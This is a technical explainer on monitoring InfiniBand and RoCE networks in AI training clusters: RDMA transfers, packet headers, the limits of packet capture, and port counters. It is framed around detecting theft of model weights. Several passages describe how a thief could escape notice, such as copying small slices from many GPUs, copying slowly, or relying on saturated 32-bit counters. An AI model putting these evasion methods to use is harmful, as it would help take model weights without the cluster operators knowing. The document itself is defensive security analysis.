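# Monitoring InfiniBand and RoCE Traffic in AI Training Clusters

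## How data moves through a training network

An AI training cluster is a large group of machines, each with several GPUs, that work together on one model. A frontier model is too big for any single machine, so the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over a dedicated network. Most GPU clusters use either InfiniBand or RoCE for this network. Both rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the operating system. InfiniBand is a switched network configured by a central program called the subnet manager. RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) carries RDMA traffic over Ethernet, the ordinary networking technology of offices and data centers.

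Monitoring such a network means collecting the per-port byte totals, logs, and packet header samples that its switches and adapters record. Operators do this mostly to find broken cables and slow machines. The records also matter for security, where the question is whether someone could copy a model's weights (the valuable numbers that training produces) without leaving a trace in these records.

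### Three networks, more or less

The switches, cables and adapters that connect the machines form a fabric, and a cluster usually has more than one. In *Network Best Practices for Artificial Intelligence Data Centre*, a slide deck for Cisco customers, Lapp (2025) reserves the back-end network for traffic between GPUs. The front-end network connects the machines to the outside world and lets administrators manage them. A storage network connects them to the disks that hold training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters. In smaller installations, the front-end network also carries storage traffic.

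NVIDIA publishes reference designs for whole clusters under the name DGX SuperPOD. The *Network Fabrics* chapter for its current Rubin GPUs specifies InfiniBand between the GPUs and Ethernet for everything else, with RoCE for storage. The chapter for the earlier B300 machines, also titled *Network Fabrics*, specifies Ethernet between the GPUs and either InfiniBand or RoCE for storage. An operator may therefore need tools for both InfiniBand and RoCE in the same data hall.

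The three networks are also not completely separate. In the Rubin design, storage and management traffic run through the same physical Ethernet switches and are separated only by VXLAN, an overlay that wraps each packet in a second set of headers. A Cisco design for GB300 machines also merges storage and management into one network. On a shared port, a byte total combines checkpoint writes with uploads to the internet. Both NVIDIA designs add an out-of-band network for repairing machines and switching them on and off.

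Within a fabric, machines attach to leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaves to each other. Large clusters often arrange the leaves in rails, so that GPU 1 of every machine in a block attaches to one rail, GPU 2 to the next, and so on. In the Rubin design, a block has 72 machines and eight rails, and any two GPUs on the same rail of a block are one switch apart. Only traffic between rails or between blocks crosses the spine. Spine port counters therefore miss copies between GPUs on the same rail in a block, which pass through only two ports of one leaf. A copy between GPUs in the same machine usually travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's separate GPU-to-GPU link, so it doesn't reach the fabric.

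There are many places to monitor. In *From Datacenter to AI Center*, Conrad (2026) counts 257,904 links in the back end of a hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster, and each link has a port at either end.

Link speeds have roughly doubled with each recent generation. InfiniBand's current grade, XDR, peaks at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 100 gigabytes per second, in each direction, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 switch has 144 such ports, for a total of 115.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). The ConnectX-9 adapter also runs at up to 800 Gb/s per port and supplies a Rubin GPU with up to 1.6 Tb/s (NVIDIA, 2026).

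Ethernet switch chips have converged on a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s. Broadcom ships its Tomahawk 6 in production volume (Converge Digest, *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch*), and Celestica sells a switch built around it with 64 ports of 1.6 Tb/s (Converge Digest, *Celestica Launches 102.4 Tbps Tomahawk 6 Switches*). NVIDIA has begun delivering Spectrum-6, which has the same capacity, twice that of the previous generation. Marvell's competing chip, with 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s, was about to reach its first customers in July (Morgan, 2026, *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*). 102.4 Tb/s was still the highest capacity in October, when Kennedy (2026) toured AWS, one of the largest buyers, for *Inside the Secretive AWS Networking Lab*.

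### One RDMA write, step by step

Suppose a program on machine A wants to put one gigabyte from its GPU's memory into the memory of a GPU on machine B.

Before any data moves, each program has its operating system register a region of memory with the adapter and create a queue pair (QP), a numbered endpoint on the adapter with one queue for sending and one for receiving. The two programs then exchange queue pair numbers, and B also sends an R_Key, a token that permits remote access to its registered memory. Both operating systems take part up to this point. A host that logs these calls will have a record that the connection exists, but not of the data that then moves across it.

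1. The program on A places a short work request in its send queue: take a gigabyte from this address, write it to that address on B, use this R_Key. The request goes straight to the adapter. Lapp's description of RDMA has the application talking directly to the hardware and bypassing the operating system's network stack.
2. A's adapter pulls the data out of GPU memory over PCIe, the bus inside the machine. The data does not pass through the CPU or main memory.
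3. The adapter cuts the data into packets. O'Reilly's *Packet Addressing Basics* gives InfiniBand's limit as 4,096 bytes of payload per packet, so a gigabyte makes at least 244,000 of them. In its security guide to InfiniBand, NVIDIA explains that the hardware also generates the addresses, the sequence number and two checksums, and that software has no access to the protocol.
4. The switches forward the packets to B.
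5. B's adapter checks the sequence number and the R_Key, drops whatever fails, writes the rest into GPU memory and returns an acknowledgement. B's CPU gets no notice of a plain write. The program on B finds out when A sends it a separate message, or when it looks at the memory.

At 800 Gb/s, the transfer takes about ten milliseconds. None of its 244,000 packets enter the Linux network stack on either machine. Ordinary host firewalls filter packets inside that stack, and capture tools such as tcpdump normally read from it, so neither handles these packets. Even a firewall set to log every connection would have no record of the transfer.

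RDMA traffic has to be controlled in the network hardware. On InfiniBand, the adapters discard packets whose partition key does not match, and so do the switches next to the hosts if the operator turns this on. In the Rubin design, storage and management traffic passes through a BlueField-4, a network adapter with its own processors, which enforces the segmentation outside the host. The adapters also keep traffic totals. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v2.10.0*, RoCE traffic on NVIDIA hardware appears under the InfiniBand counters, which is easy to miss for someone used to ordinary Ethernet statistics.

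### What a packet header gives away

RoCE version 2, the version in use today, is InfiniBand's transport layer inside an internet packet. DPDK's *ethdev*, a patch to a widely used packet-processing library, writes the format out as Ethernet, IP and UDP headers followed by the InfiniBand part. Side by side, the two kinds of packet look like this:

| Purpose | InfiniBand | RoCE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery within the local network | Local Route Header (LRH), 8 bytes: source and destination LID, service level | Ethernet header, 14 bytes: source and destination MAC address |
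| Routing between networks | Global Route Header (GRH), 40 bytes, mostly for traffic between subnets: source and destination GID | IP header, 20 or 40 bytes: source and destination IP address |
| Marking the packet as RDMA | no counterpart | UDP header, 8 bytes: destination port 4791 |
| Transport | Base Transport Header (BTH), 12 bytes: operation code, partition key, destination queue pair, sequence number | the same BTH |
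| Details of the operation | extended headers, depending on the operation | the same |
| Data | up to 4,096 bytes | up to 4,096 bytes |

On InfiniBand, the local route header (LRH) contains the source and destination addresses. Each is a local identifier (LID), a 16-bit address for one adapter port, and switches forward packets by destination LID. According to Misguided Engineering's *Packet Structure*, the subnet manager assigns LIDs when a link comes up, and they are unique only within their subnet, unlike Ethernet's hardware addresses. Identifying a machine from the source LID in a saved header therefore requires a record of which machine held that LID at the time. The global route header (GRH) contains longer addresses, called GIDs. According to Debian's *IB(3)*, these identify the port where a packet entered the network and the port that will consume it. Packets that stay inside one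 subnet usually have no GRH.

The IP addresses are the fields to read on RoCE. MAC addresses are less useful in a large cluster because each routing switch along the way replaces them. Lapp describes the UDP source port as an opaque flow identifier that switches can use to choose among paths. Unlike in most internet traffic, the port does not identify a program.

The BTH identifies which of an adapter's connections a packet belongs to. In DPDK's definition of the header, *rte_ib.h*, the partition key has 16 bits, and the destination queue pair and sequence number have 24 bits each. The header has no field for the source queue pair. According to a reply to Derek in *RoCEv2 specification*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that number is in an additional header that datagram packets carry. Bulk data normally moves over reliable connections, whose packets do not have that header. A packet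 from A to B therefore shows A's address, B's address and B's queue pair. Finding A's queue pair requires a packet from the opposite direction, such as an acknowledgement, or a record of how the connection began.

On storage networks like the one in the Rubin design, VXLAN puts another set of Ethernet, IP and UDP headers, plus its own eight-byte header, in front of the ones in the table. The outer addresses are those of the tunnel endpoints, and a monitoring tool must read about 50 bytes further into the packet to reach the BTH.

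### Bursts, spraying, planes and arithmetic in the switch

Training traffic consists of collectives, operations in which many GPUs exchange data in a synchronized pattern. In an all-reduce, each GPU contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists; in an all-to-all, each GPU sends a different piece of data to every other GPU. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) describes the resulting traffic in production clusters. At 800 Gb/s, a flow of a few to tens of megabytes finishes in roughly 100 microseconds. Because every GPU waits for the slowest one, a healthy port in a tightly coupled collective is almost always either sending at full rate or idle. This pattern repeats with each training step (667 milliseconds for a DeepSeek-V3 run on 16 machines, 2.95 seconds for Nemotron 3 Ultra on 64), so it can serve as a baseline.

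So a port running flat out is no cause for suspicion here. It is what the port is for.

Older Ethernet fabrics send each flow over a single path. Training produces a few very large flows, so two of them often share a link while another link sits idle. Khashab and colleagues measured this on 64 machines. With fixed paths, the median pair of GPUs got 300 Gb/s and some pairs got only 25. Packet spraying, which sends successive packets of one flow over different links according to how busy each link is, brought nearly all pairs to at least 377 Gb/s, or 98% of what the links could carry. Spraying makes monitoring harder because no single uplink carries the whole flow. On a leaf switch with 32 uplinks, each uplink carries about 1/32 of the flow, mixed with similar shares of other flows. The whole transfer still passes through the ports that face the sending and receiving machines.

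A multiplane adapter splits its bandwidth across several links, for example 800 Gb/s into four links of 200 Gb/s. Each link leads to a separate set of switches, called a plane, with no connection to the others. The B300 design uses two planes of 400 Gb/s. Splitting the network into planes allows it to serve more GPUs. By Conrad's figures, a two-tier network of 64-port 800G switches can serve 2,048 GPUs, while the same switches run as 256 ports of 200 Gb/s in four planes can serve 32,768. The adapter still appears to software as one device and chooses a plane for each packet, so measuring the size of a transfer across four planes requires adding up the traffic on four switch ports, each on a different leaf.

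InfiniBand switches can also do part of the computing. With SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol), the GPUs send their numbers into the network, the switches add them up along the way, and the GPUs receive the sum. This eliminates much of the machines' traffic. It also changes what it means for one GPU to send data to another, because each GPU's contribution ends at a switch and the total it receives comes from the switches, not from another machine.

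### A checkpoint against a day of training

A thief trying to steal a model would want its weights. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives their size as the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A full training checkpoint is several times larger because it includes the optimizer's working values, but a thief doesn't need those and can shrink the weights further by storing them at lower precision.

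Two terabytes is a bulk transfer by any ordinary standard. Next to training it is small. The gradients, the corrections that the GPUs compute at each step, have the same size rule as the weights, so they too come to 2 TB. Take 8,192 GPUs that hold 16 copies of the model, 512 GPUs to a copy, and let them complete a step every ten seconds. To average the gradients with the common ring form of all-reduce, each copy has to send

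2 × (15/16) × 2 TB = 3.75 TB per step,

which makes 60 TB for all sixteen, and about 518,000 TB over the 8,640 steps of a day. A stolen copy of the weights adds 0.0004% to that. The other exchanges of training, such as those between the layers of a model, would make the share smaller still.

Cluster-wide totals therefore can't reveal the theft, but traffic at a single port may. Each GPU in the example sends 7.3 GB per step and about 63 TB per day. If one GPU's adapter sends out the full 2 TB, its total for the day rises by 3%, and it transmits without the usual pauses for at least 20 seconds, the length of two training steps. A careful thief can avoid both signs by taking from each of the 512 GPUs only the slice that GPU already holds. Each GPU then sends an extra 3.9 GB, a little over half of what it sends in one ordinary step.

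The destination of a transfer matters as much as its size. Weights cross the back-end network for many legitimate reasons. For example, one group of machines may load a checkpoint and pass it on to the others, or a replacement machine may fetch its share from a neighbor. A copy that stays on the back end is still inside the cluster that already held the weights. It is a concern if the receiving machine belongs to another customer, or if someone is gathering slices of the weights on a machine that can send data outside the cluster.

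Transfers of this size are routine on the storage network, since writing checkpoints is one of its purposes. The Rubin design provides 400 GB/s of storage bandwidth for each block of 72 machines, enough to write a 2 TB checkpoint in five seconds. Reading checkpoints back is equally normal after a crash or when a team wants to test the model. An illicit read has the same size and source as a legitimate one, so to tell them apart it helps to know which machine requested the data and whether any job on that machine needed it.

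To leave the site over the network, the weights have to cross an uplink, normally the front end's, which has much less bandwidth. For the B300 design, NVIDIA recommends at least two 100 Gb/s uplinks, or 25 GB/s in total, for all traffic in and out. Sending the 2 TB of weights would fill both for 80 seconds. A transfer over the uplinks may also use ordinary TCP, which goes through the operating system, where firewalls and connection logs work as usual. But a copy doesn't have to run at full speed. At 1% of the uplinks' combined capacity, it would take a little over two hours.

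## Why recording every packet is infeasible

The back-end network carries too much data to record in full. Investigators could use a complete recording to answer most questions about a suspected copy of the weights, because it would contain every packet sent between machines, including the source and destination addresses and the destination queue pair. If the traffic were unencrypted, the recording would also contain the weights.

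### From one port to a cluster

A fully loaded 800 Gb/s port carries 100 GB/s, or 8.64 petabytes (PB) a day, in each direction. A 51.2 Tb/s switch, with half the capacity of the newest chips, has 64 such ports and forwards 6.4 TB/s, or 553 PB a day.

Adding up the traffic at every switch would count many packets two or three times, since a packet may cross a leaf, a spine and another leaf. Recording only what each adapter sends captures every packet once. If each GPU in the 8,192-GPU cluster from the checkpoint example has one 800 Gb/s port, the ports can together send 819 TB/s, or about 71 exabytes (EB, 1,000 PB each) a day.

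No training job keeps its ports full all day, because, as Avesani and colleagues point out, the GPUs alternate between communicating and computing. How long the ports sit idle depends on the job. *SpecInF* (2025) reports that a small job on four GPUs spent nearly 30% of its GPU time waiting for communication. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks, *FlexLink* (2025) cites a figure of up to 43.6%, but only for the forward pass, the part of a step in which the model computes its output. These figures are only rough guides, because they measure how long GPUs wait rather than how long links are busy, and some of that communication never leaves the machine. The table uses 30% as a middle case. Its last row counts only the gradient averaging from the checkpoint example, 60 TB per ten-second step, which keeps the ports busy less than 1% of the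 time.

| 8,192 ports of 800 Gb/s | Sent per second, on average | Sent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always full | 819 TB | 70.8 EB |
| Busy 30% of the time | 246 TB | 21.2 EB |
| Gradient averaging only | 6 TB | 0.52 EB |

The idle time reduces the total volume of data but not the peak rate. During a burst, each port still produces 100 GB every second, and the recording equipment has to accept all of it.

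### Getting a copy of the traffic

An optical tap is a splitter that diverts part of the light in a fibre into a second fibre. It doesn't slow the network down, and nobody can switch it off from the monitored machine. But it only provides access to the traffic and doesn't reduce the volume of data. Each direction of a link needs its own receiver, and each receiver gets the full 100 GB/s.

A mirror port needs no new cabling inside the link. The operator configures a switch to copy traffic from certain ports to another port. An 800 Gb/s mirror port can carry the traffic of one full port in one direction, but the other 63 ports on a 64-port switch can forward 63 times that much. Lower average traffic doesn't help much, because the ports in a collective tend to burst at the same time. *Enabling efficient application monitoring in cloud data centers using SDN* (2019) adds that mirroring runs at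 low priority, so a switch may degrade or suspend it when ordinary traffic is heavy. Bulk transfers during a busy training step create such heavy traffic.

An operator could still mirror everything by reserving enough ports. A 64-port leaf switch would then connect 21 adapters instead of 32, with 21 uplinks and 21 ports for copies of what the adapters send. The cluster would need about 50% more leaves, plus a device to receive the copies from each mirror port. *Understanding the Micro-Behaviors of Hardware Offloaded Network Stacks with Lumina* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a small system of this kind, built to test RDMA adapters. Its switch mirrors every RDMA packet between two servers, and the setup requires two more servers, with at least the same total throughput, to receive the copies.

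The remaining place to copy packets is the adapter. RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system, so tcpdump normally can't capture it, but NVIDIA's *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer* lets an administrator capture RoCE packets by running tcpdump on the RDMA device. NVIDIA warns that this can slow the RDMA traffic, and one likely reason is the limited bandwidth of the bus inside the machine. A 16-lane PCIe 6.0 connection has a bandwidth of about 128 GB/s (Avesani et al.). An adapter receiving at 800 Gb/s already uses 100 GB/s of that to fill GPU memory, and a second copy for the recording would bring the total to 200 GB/s.

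The software starts losing packets much earlier. In *Sniffer tool that captures high-speed RoCE traffic for Linux*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes recording RoCE traffic from a mirror port with tcpdump. At full speed, tcpdump captured only the TCP packets at the beginning and end of the test. It captured RoCE packets when the user slowed the traffic to about a twentieth of the target speed, but still lost some.

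On InfiniBand, ibdump writes packets from an NVIDIA adapter to a file for later analysis. A user in *ibdump not working for 100G Mellanox card, MLNX_OFED 3.4.1* quotes documentation that limits ibdump's RoCE support to the old ConnectX-3 adapters. In *How to capture ROCEv2 packages?*, another user posted the tool's start-up message, which lists a maximum burst size of 4,096. If that number counts packets, the buffer holds about 0.17 milliseconds of traffic from an 800 Gb/s port running at full rate.

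Purpose-built hardware can avoid the slowdown. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) describes a programmable network adapter with a built-in sniffer that captures 100 Gb/s in both directions without reducing performance, but a current training port is eight times as fast. Any capture on the host also has a security weakness, because someone who has taken control of the machine may be able to turn the capture off.

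### Storing it

Commercial recorders have reached the speed of a single training port. GL Communications' *Duplex 400G Wirespeed Packet Capture and Extraction Solution for High-Speed Networks* describes a rack server with two 96-core processors and up to 20 solid-state drives. The server continuously writes two 400 Gb/s streams to disk, a total of 100 GB/s, or 6 TB a minute. That is enough for one direction of an adapter that splits its 800 Gb/s over two links. The 240 TB of storage fills in 40 minutes, after which new packets overwrite the oldest. GL lists only Ethernet rates, so the server suits RoCE but not InfiniBand.

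FMADIO's *Think Bigger* describes an appliance with more storage but less speed. It holds 1,440 TB in two rack units and records at a sustained 200 Gb/s, a rate that fills it in 16 hours. A rival product from cPacket also records at 200 Gb/s, according to APMdigest's *cPacket Introduces Packet Capture cStor 200S*. Some capture cards can hold a burst in memory before it goes to disk. Napatech (2023) specifies 680 milliseconds of buffering for a burst on two 100 Gb/s ports, with no loss for packets of 64 to 10,000 bytes. A port that is busy for three seconds of a ten-second training step would need a 300 GB buffer.

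The speed of capture hardware depends on packet size, because even a short packet takes some work to process. With 64-byte packets, each of GL's capture cards can capture 246 million packets per second, only 41% of what a 400 Gb/s link can deliver. Bulk training traffic is easier to capture, because a full 800 Gb/s port carries only about 24 million packets per second when each packet has 4,096 bytes of payload.

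Keeping only the headers still leaves too much data to record. RoCE headers take up 54 bytes through the end of the Base Transport Header, or about 104 with VXLAN, so 128 bytes per packet is enough. This cuts the volume by a factor of 32, but 24 million packets per second still produce about 3 GB/s per port in each direction, or 265 TB a day. For the 8,192 ports at 30% load, the headers alone come to about 650 PB a day, more than the complete packets in the gradient-only case. Smaller packets increase the header volume. At the 1,024-byte payload size set on the adapter in the second ibdump thread, a full 800 Gb/s port would produce around 12 GB/s of headers.

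Processing the headers is hard too. In *Real-Time Flow Measurements and Telemetry Collection*, Kfoury, Mazloum and colleagues (2025) put a programmable switch behind an optical tap and had it send short reports to a collector instead of packets. The collector could take in about 20 million reports per second, so a single fully loaded training port would overwhelm it if the switch sent one report for every packet.

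The volume falls much further if the hardware keeps one running total per flow. Cardigliano (2025), in *Squeezing Network Adapters*, tracked flows on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 adapter without loss at 100 Gb/s with 200-byte packets, or about 56 million packets per second. The flow table holds up to 2 million flows at a time. That should be plenty for training, which produces a small number of large, periodic flows on each host, according to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*. The table records how much data went where, but it doesn't keep the packets, so their contents and the exact order of events can't be inspected later. Random header sampling instead keeps a small fraction of the headers.

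One mirror port cannot carry the traffic of two fully loaded ports, and a sniffer cannot move 200 GB/s through a 128 GB/s bus. A tap and a dedicated recorder on every port would avoid both limits, but would be expensive. The example cluster would need 8,192 of GL's servers, or eight for every eight-GPU machine. Storing one day of traffic at 30% load would fill about 14,700 of FMADIO's appliances.

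Storage looks more affordable in the gradient-only case, where a day of traffic would need 360 appliances for complete packets or about a dozen for the headers. A determined operator could buy that much storage, but the equipment in front of it would still have to accept every burst at full speed on all 8,192 ports at once.

### Where packet capture works

Recording one suspect port for a few seconds is manageable. Ten seconds at full rate produces 1 TB per direction, which fits on a single drive, but a system fast enough to keep up must first write it across several drives. A switch can mirror one direction of the port's traffic without exceeding the mirror port's capacity, but mirroring both directions takes two mirror ports.

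A recorder that starts on an alarm misses whatever came before it, and copying 2 TB at full speed takes only 20 seconds. GL Communications' *Continuous 400 Gbps Packet Recording and Intelligent Traffic Analysis* (2026) describes both event-triggered recording and a circular mode that always retains the latest traffic. In circular mode, an operator has up to 40 minutes to notice unusual traffic on a port running at full speed and save the recording, but only if the recorder was already on that port. A thief who takes one slice of the 2 TB from each of 512 GPUs needs about 40 milliseconds per port, and a recorder on one of those ports would capture only 3.9 GB.

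Filters can make the available storage last longer. GL's hardware filters select packets by MAC address, VLAN, IP address, tunnel, and TCP or UDP parameters, so an operator could record only the RoCE traffic between two machines. These parameters don't include InfiniBand transport fields, so an operator can isolate a single queue pair only after recording.

Management networks are slow enough to record in full. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) describes a university cluster of 89 machines, each with a 100 Gb/s InfiniBand adapter and a separate 1 Gb/s Ethernet port for out-of-band management traffic. Even if all 89 sent management traffic at the maximum rate, they would produce 961 TB a day, and one FMADIO appliance could hold a day and a half of it. Real management traffic is far lighter. The recording won't contain data copied over the InfiniBand ports, but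 it may contain the login or remote command that started the copy.

Dropped packets are also few enough to report one by one. InMon, which developed the sFlow monitoring standard, describes switches that send a notice for each dropped packet, with 128 bytes of its header and the reason for the drop. Random sampling would usually miss these packets because they are rare. If an access rule on the switch stops a machine from reaching another customer's machine, the notice can identify both machines. Drop notices may not reveal data being copied between machines that are allowed to communicate, because the copy may not cause any drops.

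Continuous capture is most useful at the edge of the cluster, where data leaves for the outside world. CAIDA's *Acquire and Deploy 100GB packet capture monitor*, a plan from an internet research group, lists two ordinary servers and a capture card for one 100 Gb/s backbone link. NVIDIA's B300 design requires at least two uplinks of that speed. If a cluster has exactly two, a single FMADIO appliance could record all outgoing data for 16 hours at full load.

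Most uplinks carry less than that. Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *XNET*, monitored a mirrored 100 Gb/s link between a large academic network and the internet. Hourly averages ranged from 7 to 25 Gb/s, with a peak of 87 Gb/s. At those averages, 1,440 TB of storage would hold between five and nineteen days of traffic. Payloads at the edge are usually encrypted, but addresses, times and sizes remain readable.

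XNET runs on an ordinary server and keeps only some packets, chosen by how much their destination matters. This cut the recorded traffic by 78 to 84% with no accidental loss. In tests at 100 Gb/s, writing packets to disk was the slowest step, which is a good reason to write fewer. XNET's rules are designed to catch malware, but they would also catch some thefts of weights. It keeps all traffic to addresses that no more than 15 local machines have recently contacted, even if the address belongs to a cloud provider, so it would record an upload to a thief's own rented server in full. For cloud addresses that more machines have contacted, it keeps only the first 20 packets of each flow. If a thief sent the weights to a widely used file-sharing service at such an address, the saved packets would show that a connection existed and perhaps the service's name, but not that 2 TB went through it.

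## Port counters

Every port on a switch or adapter keeps running totals of the bytes and packets that pass through it. The hardware updates these port counters at the link's full speed, so an operator can monitor every port in a cluster without recording equipment. However, each counter is a single total that combines a thief's bytes with everyone else's.

### What the hardware counts

The InfiniBand specification defines a common set of counters. According to the InfiniBand Trade Association's *What's new* (2025), the current release dates from July 2025 and is available to the association's members. Public manuals repeat the definitions needed here.

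PortXmitData measures outgoing traffic and PortRcvData incoming traffic. According to NVIDIA's manual for Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), a product for managing InfiniBand networks, PortXmitData covers each packet from its first header to just before its final checksum. It excludes link packets, the short messages neighboring ports use to control the flow of data.

Both counters measure data in four-byte units. For example, a machine might send 2 TB of model weights in 488 million full-size packets. Headers and a checksum add 24 bytes to each, so the port sends about 2.01 TB and PortXmitData rises by 503 billion.

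The UFM manual labels the counter "in bytes" but defines it as bytes divided by four. In UFM's telemetry output, a field with nearly the same name gives plain bytes per sampling period, according to NVIDIA. An operator who confuses the two will read a 2 TB copy as 0.5 TB or 8 TB. The operator can check which unit a counter uses by sending a file of known size and seeing how much the counter increases.

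These counters are the most useful for security:

| Counter | What it counts | Original width | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortXmitData, PortRcvData | Data sent and received, in groups of four bytes | 32 bits | How much data moved |
| PortXmitPkts, PortRcvPkts | Packets sent and received | 32 bits | Average packet size, together with the data counters |
| PortXmitDataSL, PortRcvDataSL | Data for each service level (optional) | 32 bits | Which class of traffic grew |
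| PortXmitConstraintErrors, PortRcvConstraintErrors | Packets that a switch port blocked, for example for a wrong partition key | 8 bits | Attempts to reach a forbidden machine |
| PortRcvSwitchRelayErrors | Packets that a switch could not forward, for example for lack of a route to the destination LID | 16 bits | Attempts to find machines by guessing addresses, or a routing fault |
| PortXmitDiscards | Outgoing packets dropped at a congested or inactive port | 16 bits | Data that entered a switch but did not leave |
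| PortXmitWait | Clock ticks in which a port had data to send but sent none | 32 bits | Congestion, which a large copy can cause |

Average packet size helps distinguish a sender from a receiver. A machine that sends bulk data transmits packets of about 4,100 bytes, while a machine that only receives it transmits acknowledgements of about 30 bytes. During training, most machines both send and receive bulk data.

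A service level is a number from 0 to 15 in the packet header that determines the packet's priority. If an operator gives storage and training different service levels, the per-level counters measure their traffic separately on a shared port. But the sending machine sets the service level, so a thief who controls that machine may be able to choose the level where a large transfer looks normal.

Of the counters in the table, constraint errors come closest to a security alarm. They increase when a switch enforces partitions and a machine tries to send across a partition boundary. Copying data between two machines in the same partition doesn't cause constraint errors. A few errors may come from a configuration mistake. An 8-bit counter stops increasing after 255 blocked packets, so an operator who doesn't clear it will miss later attempts. UFM also lists extended versions of these counters.

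According to NVIDIA's *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual v2.13.0* (2023), each PortXmitWait count on Quantum switches represents the time it takes to send eight bytes, so the counter must be converted to get seconds. If it rises by 12.5 billion on an 800 Gb/s port, the port has spent a total of one second waiting, long enough to send 100 GB. Training alone can cause such a rise, as can a full-speed copy that competes with training.

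### How to read a counter

Every InfiniBand device must run a performance management agent, a small program that answers requests for the device's counters (O'Reilly, *The Role of Performance Management (PM)*). The standard tool for sending these requests is perfquery (Rosenstock, 2017, *perfquery(8)*). To read port 1 of the device with LID 32, an administrator types `perfquery -x 32 1`, where `-x` selects the 64-bit counters. The tool sends a management datagram across the InfiniBand network to that LID, and the agent reads the port's registers and replies over the same network.

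Other options retrieve data by service level or operation code, if the device supports this. Operation codes distinguish RDMA writes from RDMA reads, in which the receiving machine requests the data. A port that receives terabytes of read responses belongs to a machine that requested that data. Training software and storage systems can also use reads, so this alone isn't suspicious.

A second tool, ibdiagnet, covers the whole fabric. NVIDIA's *Port Counters* lists the basic and extended counters among those ibdiagnet collects by default, with a one-second pause between samples. Collecting the per-service-level counters requires an extra option. UFM queries the counters continuously on a schedule.

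A Linux machine also exposes its adapter's counters as files. The kernel's *sysfs interface common for all infiniband devices* describes 64-bit totals for data and packets, plus separate totals for unicast packets (sent to one destination) and multicast packets (sent to several). A kernel change by Lameter uses the 64-bit counters if the device has them and the older ones otherwise.

On a RoCE network, the operator usually reads the switches through their management ports. A collector can poll each switch for its totals over SNMP, an old and widely supported protocol, or subscribe once over gNMI, a newer one, and receive continuing updates. Both provide byte and packet counts in each direction, along with errors and discards. The byte total covers all Ethernet traffic on the port, including ordinary TCP. On the machines, the Linux command `ethtool -S` prints the adapter's Ethernet statistics,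 while NVIDIA adapters count RoCE traffic in counters with the InfiniBand names.

InfiniBand counters can lose detail when software converts them to the general format of SNMP. *sFlow InfiniBand Structures* (Almog and Phaal, 2013) defines such a conversion for the sFlow monitoring standard. It counts incoming packets with a wrong partition key in the same "discards" total as management packets dropped for lack of buffer space. An operator looking for partition violations should keep the original counters.

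### Why 32 bits are not enough

A 32-bit counter can't go above 4,294,967,295. For PortXmitData that is 17.2 GB, which an 800 Gb/s port sends in 0.17 seconds.

The counter then stops, as Red Hat's *InfiniBand performance counter stops counting at 4.3 billion* confirms for the data and packet counters of ConnectX adapters. O'Reilly's *Optional PM Attributes* gives the same rule for the specification's optional counters, which stay at their maximum until someone clears them. A full counter therefore gives the same reading after 17.2 GB as after 17.2 TB. SNMP's 32-bit counters instead start again from zero. They count single bytes, so at 800 Gb/s they restart every 0.04 seconds, and a collector that reads them once a minute can't determine how many times they have restarted.

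Rosenstock (2006) calculated in the thread *sysfs exposure of port counters useless?* that a common link of the time could already fill the data counter in 16 seconds. In the same thread, a Cisco engineer described a switch that read and cleared its counters every second and kept larger totals in software. On a full 800 Gb/s port, that method would record only 17.2 GB of every 100 GB, because the counter would fill before each read. The performance manager in OpenSM, an open-source subnet manager, works similarly, and its example configuration reads the counters every 180 seconds. Up to 18 TB can pass through an 800 Gb/s port in that time.

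The 64-bit counters remove the problem. Each data counter can record 73.8 exabytes, which would take a port running continuously at full speed 23 years to fill. These counters used to be optional, so old monitoring software may still read the 32-bit set. A data counter that stays at exactly 4,294,967,295 is a clear sign of this. The per-service-level counters fill just as quickly in their 32-bit form.

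### What a total leaves out

A 64-bit counter counts every byte that passes between two readings, however far apart they are, so data copied slowly still adds to the total. But the total doesn't show when the bytes passed within the interval, where they went or why they were sent.

Take the 8,192-GPU cluster again, where each GPU sends 7.3 GB per ten-second step to average the gradients. Ignoring other traffic, its port sends 44 GB per minute and 26.4 TB in ten hours. Now someone copies the 2 TB of weights in one of three ways, while the operator reads the counters once a minute:

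| How the thief copies 2 TB | Extra data on one port in the busiest minute | Extra data on that port over ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| From one GPU at full speed | 2,000 GB (normal: 44 GB) | 2 TB, or 7.6% |
| From one GPU, spread over ten hours | 3.3 GB | 2 TB, or 7.6% |
| One slice from each of 512 GPUs | 3.9 GB | 3.9 GB, or 0.015% |

The full-speed copy is obvious because the port sends about 46 times its usual amount. The slow copy is hard to see in any single minute. Training steps vary slightly in length, so a minute sometimes contains five or seven bursts instead of six, which changes the total by 7.3 GB. Over ten hours, the total still varies by only about one burst, while the stolen data adds up to 2 TB. An operator can calculate the expected total from the number of completed steps in the training log and find the excess.

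This comparison can't detect the slices unless the job's traffic is predictable to within a few parts in ten thousand. Real jobs also restart, save checkpoints and replace broken machines, and each of these can add more than 3.9 GB to a port's total. But if all the slices go to one machine, that machine's port receives 2 TB, which is as easy to see as in the first two cases.

Port counters don't record the timing of traffic between readings, even when the excess is obvious. An increase of 2 TB in one minute could be a 20-second burst at full speed or a steady 33 GB/s. Reading the counters more often narrows this down, and some switches can read them many times per millisecond, but the readings still don't include the traffic's destination.

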